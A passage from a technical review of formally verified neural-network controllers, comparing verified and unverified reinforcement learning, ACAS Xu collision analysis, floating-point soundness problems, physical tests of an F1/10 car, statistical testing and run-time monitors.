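In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) measured both return and provability for their own method and five others that pursue safety without a proof. Their training starts by proving safety over one step, then extends the horizon step by step. It records the regions that came close to danger so that later training does not undo earlier proofs. If the proof still fails for some starting states, the method trains an additional controller for them, and the starting state determines which controller runs.

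The table compares the verified controllers with the highest return and the longest fully verified horizon among the other five methods. The two best figures often come from different methods:

| Task | Return, best alternative | Return, verified | Steps proved, best alternative | Steps proved, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 383 | 214 | 8 | 80 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 393 | 401 | 13 | 50 |
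| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 411 | 401 | 14 | 50 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 374 | 364 | 8 | 50 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 145 | 122 | 4 | 15 |

In the three middle tasks, the returns differ by less than 3%, which is within or close to the variation between runs. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, the return fell by 16%. The alternative with a return of 145 stayed safe for a full run from only 88% of the sampled starting states, so some of its return may have come from risky behavior.

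Lane following is the exception, with a loss of 44%. The controller that earned a return of 383 was safe from more than 99.9% of the sampled starting states, so safety does not seem to be the reason for the loss. The verifier had also proved that controller safe for 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting regions. Extending the proof to the remaining 0.2% lowered the return by 169 points.

Wu and colleagues' method of choosing a controller by starting state could avoid most of the 44% loss. The high-return controller could run in the 99.8% of regions where it has a proof, and the verified one in the rest, so every region would still have a proof for 80 steps. If returns are similar across regions, the average would be about 382.7. Nearly all of the loss would then come from using one controller everywhere rather than from requiring a proof.

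### Which costs are inherent

Only one of the two parts of the performance loss, the part due to safety, follows from the specification alone. Real uncertainty about sensors or disturbances adds to this loss, and better verification cannot remove what it adds. Some computation is also unavoidable, although designers can choose whether to do it in training, in verification or at run time.

Much of the loss in these experiments had causes other than verifiability. Krasowski and colleagues changed the result from −0.42 to −0.11 by recording overrides differently, and the lost return in lane following probably came from the choice of a single controller. Better training methods can correct both problems. Many of the gains are equally unreliable as evidence, because a verified controller can beat an unverified one on the same reward only if the unverified one was not the best available. A fairer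 test would take the verified controller, continue training it for reward alone, and keep the best version. Any increase in return would be a lower bound on the return lost to the safety requirement and the proof together.

Over-approximation is harder to classify. For the braking car, it is clearly a weakness of the verifier, and smaller boxes remove most of it. With many state variables, smaller boxes could still avoid the loss in principle, but they soon require too much computation, so the loss can be permanent.

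This is the best remaining argument that verifiability reduces performance, but current experiments can hardly test it. They find small losses mostly on tasks with few state variables, where verifiers are precise. Nobody has a closed-loop proof for a good controller on a task like Humanoid, so we don't know how much requiring such a proof would reduce return.

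## How far a guarantee holds outside the model

A proof about a controller applies only to a model of the machine. Whether the proof is worth the computing time and any lost return depends on how well its guarantee holds on the real machine. No proof can settle this by itself, because somebody still has to check that the model's equations describe the machine.

A typical proof of closed-loop safety makes six assumptions:

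- **Known dynamics.** The equations of motion are correct, or wrong by no more than a stated amount. A car with worn brakes needs more road to stop than the equations predict, so a collision may already be unavoidable in a state that the proof counts as safe.
- **Bounded noise.** Disturbances stay within fixed limits, as in Xiong and Jagannathan's linear systems. A single stronger gust can push the state out of the verified set, and the proof does not cover what happens next.
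- **Exact measurement.** The controller receives the true state. With a faulty sensor, it may choose the right action for the wrong state.
- **A starting set.** The run begins in a state that the proof covers. Engineers can enlarge this set, or check the state before they hand over control.
- **A finite horizon.** The run ends within the time that the proof covers. After that the machine has no guarantee, but certificates and looped contracts can remove the limit.
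- **Real-number arithmetic.** The computer evaluates the network exactly. A real processor rounds most results, so its action can differ from the one in the proof.

### Verified decisions and unsafe encounters

A proof can also fail to establish what matters, even when all its assumptions are true. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft. Its original design used a huge lookup table, which an early prototype compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks. Once a second, one network issues one of five advisories: do nothing, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

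These networks became a standard test for verifiers, mostly for properties of single decisions, such as commanding a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop instead. They made the system's task easy by assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advisories instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

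The method works backwards from collisions, defined as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. It divides these states into about 1.27 million pieces. For each piece, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and runs the networks to check whether they would have issued the advisory that led there. It repeats this step until no earlier state remains or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is inactive. To keep the number of network inputs finite, the method rounds each state before passing it to a network. It then replays any collision on the original system without rounding.

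It usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one encounter, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is slow and the two still collide. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when an advisory turns it back. In a third, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder's bearing passes directly behind the aircraft, so the network's input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause.

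A proof about a single decision can be correct without showing that the aircraft will avoid a collision. For example, if the property requires the network to command a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead, the network can satisfy it with a turn that comes too late, goes the wrong way or ends too soon. Whether a turn prevents a collision depends on how the aircraft moves and on later advisories, which the property doesn't cover.

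Bak and Tran proved the system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs, so a manufacturer would have to build in the rounding to rely on the proof. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

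### Learning the equations from data

For many machines, engineers know which forces act but not how strong they are. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, train a neural controller and a Lyapunov function for such systems. The designer supplies a list of possible terms, and the data determine their coefficients. For a pendulum with angle θ, angular velocity ω and motor torque u, the model might be

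ω̇ = a·sin θ + bω + cu,

where a, b and c are unknown. Three exact measurements are enough to calculate them if the measurements are varied enough. If the pendulum hung straight down in all three, sin θ would always be zero and the data would contain no information about a.

Real measurements contain errors, so many models may fit the data. Suppose that the system is ẋ = ax + u and that, at x = 1 with u = 0, the measured rate of change is 0.5, give or take 0.1. Then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The controller u = −0.55x stabilises the system if a is 0.5 but not if it is 0.6, while u = −0.7x stabilises it for every value in that range. Hu and colleagues similarly require the Lyapunov function to fall for every model that fits the data. Their proof uses a solver for most of the region and a separate calculation for the small neighbourhood of the target, which many other proofs leave out.

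The method replaces exact knowledge of the dynamics with three weaker assumptions: the list of candidate terms includes every term that matters, the data are varied enough, and the measurement errors have a known bound. The list can include unnecessary terms, though they require more data. But if it omits a term that matters, such as air resistance, the certificate does not cover the real machine. Hu and colleagues tested the method only on numerical examples.

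### Noise without a fixed limit

Wind has no strict maximum, so a guarantee for every possible gust may be unobtainable. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) instead defines a *p-region of attraction*, which contains every starting state from which the system settles at its target with probability at least p.

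The noise in their model is Brownian motion, a continuous random process with no upper limit. They learn a Lyapunov function V and use a solver to check that its expected rate of change is negative wherever V is below some level c, except at the target. The system then stays in this region and settles at the target with probability at least

1 − V(x₀)/c,

where x₀ is the starting state. For example, with V(x) = x² and c = 1, the guarantee is 96% from x₀ = 0.2 but only 75% from x₀ = 0.5. To guarantee 95%, the start must be within 0.22 of the target, although the checked region extends to 1.

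The noise makes the condition on V harder to meet. Suppose V = x² and the system moves towards zero at rate −x, with random disturbances of size 0.5x. Without the noise, V would change at a rate of −2x². Random movement in either direction raises the average of x², so the actual average rate is −1.75x², which is still negative.

The theory requires the noise to disappear at the target, as it does in this example. A drone hovering in steady turbulence does not meet this requirement, because the wind keeps pushing it away from the target. One could guarantee only that the drone stays close to the target.

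### Controllers that act on camera images

A controller that uses a camera receives thousands of pixel values instead of a few state variables. The usual robustness proofs let each pixel vary independently by a small amount, which suits camera noise but not movement of the camera. A slight change in the camera's angle can change every pixel, and limits wide enough to cover those changes would also include images that no camera could produce.

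*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) avoids this by describing how the state produces the image. It divides the scene into objects and specifies how each one moves. In Acrobot, a simulated robot with two linked arms, the image of the first arm rotates with its joint angle. The image of the second arm rotates with its own angle and shifts with the end of the first arm.

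The method calculates linear bounds on each pixel as a function of these movements, then combines the bounds for each object into bounds on the whole image. Standard bound propagation carries these through the controller and the dynamics to the next reachable set. The uncertainty comes from only two angles, however many pixels the image has. Estornell and colleagues used this method to compute sound reachable sets for Acrobot, a pendulum and a cart-pole.

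The guarantee depends on how the camera image is modelled. Objects must look and move only as specified, so the proof would no longer apply if a shadow or an unexpected object appeared in front of the camera. A neural network that generates realistic images could capture more of these effects, but Estornell and colleagues warn that sets of images derived from such a network may not contain every real observation.

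### Rounding in the deployed network

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that such errors can make verifiers accept false claims, and developed a search for inputs that expose them.

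More careful arithmetic inside the verifier does not solve the problem if the deployed network calculates differently. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid sums like the one above in an image classifier and used them as switches. One altered classifier was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit. They tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN from the α,β-CROWN family, in ten configurations, and all ten missed a switch that depended on the precision.

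Those networks were sabotaged, and ordinary ones seem much safer. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates on three normally trained image classifiers. The search found some for image changes of about two millionths or less, but none at the usual sizes. Murray then altered one network by adding huge numbers that cancel exactly in real arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in floating point. Its accuracy barely changed, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. Murray also built a certifier that accounts for rounding and takes milliseconds per image.

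Small errors can matter more in a control loop if the safety rule leaves no margin for error. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, give the example of a robot that can only drive towards a wall or stop. With exact arithmetic, it is safe if it never chooses a speed that would take it past the wall before its next decision. But if it is touching the wall and a rounding error turns a speed of 0 into 0.001, it crashes. Stopping earlier only delays the crash, because the same error can recur at every step, so the robot needs to be able to reverse. If its speed can be off by 10 centimetres per second and it decides once a second, at 5 centimetres from the wall it must choose a reverse speed of at least 5 centimetres per second.

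Researchers found the same fault in a cruise control that had been proved safe in real arithmetic. Its rule relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues revised the rule and proved the network safe for an unlimited time with errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration. Verifying the network took 9.3 minutes instead of 2. Another tool then took 1.5 hours to generate code that keeps rounding errors within that limit. The limit can also cover imprecise sensors and brakes, but the designer would then have to divide it among all the sources of error.

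### Verified controllers on real machines

The F1/10 racing car is one of the few cases in which proofs have been compared directly with physical tests. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained 12 controllers for the car, each using 21 laser distance readings, and tried to verify that each could take a right-angled bend without hitting a wall. The verification succeeded for seven. They then tested all 12 in a real corridor with the same dimensions, running each controller ten times.

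The model assumes that every laser beam measures the distance to the nearest wall. Real beams sometimes bounce off shiny surfaces and fail to return, so the car detects open space where there is a wall. Ivanov and colleagues tested the car with most of these surfaces covered and again with them exposed. Grouping the controllers by how finely the verifier had to divide the starting positions gives these totals:

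| Result of verification | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with pieces 0.5 cm wide | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Proved with pieces 0.2 cm wide | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Not proved | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

A proof was a poor predictor of safety on the real car. With the surfaces covered, about 90% of runs were safe whether or not the controller had a proof. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the remaining crashes to laser faults they could not eliminate. With the surfaces exposed, one of the verified controllers crashed in all ten runs.

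The ease of the proof was a better predictor of how much reflections affected a controller. The five controllers whose proofs needed the least splitting were almost unaffected, perhaps because a controller that reacts smoothly to its inputs is both easier to bound and less sensitive to a missing beam. But all five were trained with one algorithm and the two that needed finer splitting were trained with another, so the algorithm may explain the difference.

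Simulations with five beams missing near the bend reproduced the crashes, so the model could have included the fault, but Ivanov and colleagues could not train a controller that handled it. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies the same car and treats the reflections as adversarial noise.

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) reports tests of small verified networks on a physical cart-pole and quadrotor. Networks trained to control the machine directly transferred better than those trained to correct an existing model-based controller. One of the correcting networks had passed verification at 50 decisions a second, but the real cart kept oscillating. The paper attributes the poorer transfer mainly to the model-based controller, which performed badly when the model was wrong. On the quadrotor, neither reinforcement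 learning baseline produced a verified controller.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

These results support the rival approach of running the controller many times and using the outcomes to bound its failure rate. If a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the chance would be lower if the failure rate were higher. So 3,000 runs without a failure support a failure rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence, and in general n such runs support a rate below about 3/n.

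Testing takes the same number of runs for a pendulum with two variables as for a humanoid robot with dozens, and nobody has to write down the equations or find a certificate. If the tests use the deployed program and hardware, the results include the effects of rounding errors. Tests on the physical machine also include faults that nobody thought to model, such as the car's reflections. A million simulations without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below three in a million. Li and colleagues had more than a million such simulations for their 12-variable quadrotor, whose certificate failed.

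Sampling can also include states in the safe region that a formal proof leaves out. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, alternate between training a controller and testing it statistically. Their safe regions were 6 times larger than mathematically certified ones for a cart-pole and 224 times larger for a quadrotor in three dimensions. If these figures compare volumes in 4 and 12 dimensions, both regions are about 1.6 times as wide in each direction as the certified ones. They also found that the size of the region could indicate, before deployment, how good a controller was. In physical experiments, their controllers outperformed established ones, even under severe disturbances.

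The calculation is valid only if engineers choose the controller before the test. If they try 100 controllers that each fail 0.1% of the time, about five will complete 3,000 runs without failing, just by luck. They therefore need to test the controller they select on new runs.

### Rare states and changed conditions

Defenders of formal proof reply that a low average failure rate can hide a state in which the controller always fails. Bak and Tran compared their method with 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, there were 0.07 collisions per batch on average, so about 93% of batches would have none. A batch with no collisions is valid evidence for a collision rate below two in a million, but the dangerous encounters still exist, and in this model they always end in a collision.

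The random simulated encounters could also have led an engineer to conclude that only slow aircraft were at risk. With converging altitudes, every collision they produced involved an aircraft flying at less than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

The statistical guarantee also depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose a car always crashes at one type of junction, which appears in 0.01% of test drives. The car still has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 test drives without a crash. If the owner then moves to a town where 5% of drives include that junction, the crash rate rises 500-fold. A proof that covers every junction would remain valid after the move. A search for rare failures can also help when tests find none. In Car2D, for example, ReachECO found a possible collision after 1,000 safe runs.

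This reply works only for changes inside the model. Replacing matt walls with shiny ones invalidated the racing car's proofs, and a few dozen real drives revealed a fault that computation on the original model could not have found. Physical tests are better than proofs at finding common failures that the model omits, but worse at finding rare failures that it includes. Engineers therefore have good reason to use a proof where one is feasible and still test the machine, although both methods can miss a rare failure that the model omits.

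### Checking the assumptions during operation

Another way to protect a proof is to check its assumptions while the machine is running. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch describes ModelPlex, which turns a verified model into a *run-time monitor*. The monitor tests whether the model allows the change between successive measurements. ModelPlex does the difficult reasoning in advance, so each check needs only simple arithmetic. A further proof links a passed check to the original safety theorem.

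A shield checks the controller's actions, but the same kind of monitor can also check assumptions about the environment. The car in the first section is safe only on the assumption that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. If the monitor measures 9, the assumption is false and the car can switch to a fallback controller.

The alarm may sound too late. With both cars at 30 metres per second, the original rule requires their positions to differ by more than 38.75 metres. If the lead car brakes at 9 metres per second squared, the difference has to be at least 45 metres, so a follower at the original minimum could crash even if it braked at once. The designer can prove safety for braking of up to 9 and set the alarm at 8, so that it sounds while the proof still holds, but the follower must then stay 6.25 metres further back at this speed.

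Mitsch also suggests, as future research, recording how close the controller comes to danger in simulation and comparing this with how close it comes in operation. A persistent difference could reveal worn parts or unfamiliar conditions before any single measurement exceeds the model's limits. The idea has not yet been tested in experiments.

A monitor depends on the machine's own sensors. In a straight corridor, it could flag a laser reading that jumps from 1 metre to 5 in a tenth of a second, because the racing car cannot move that fast. At a corner, the same jump may be correct because the beam has just passed the end of a wall. The fallback controller can also depend on the assumption that failed. If the brakes are worn, a monitor may detect that the car is slowing less than the model predicts, but the fallback still has to stop the car with the same brakes.
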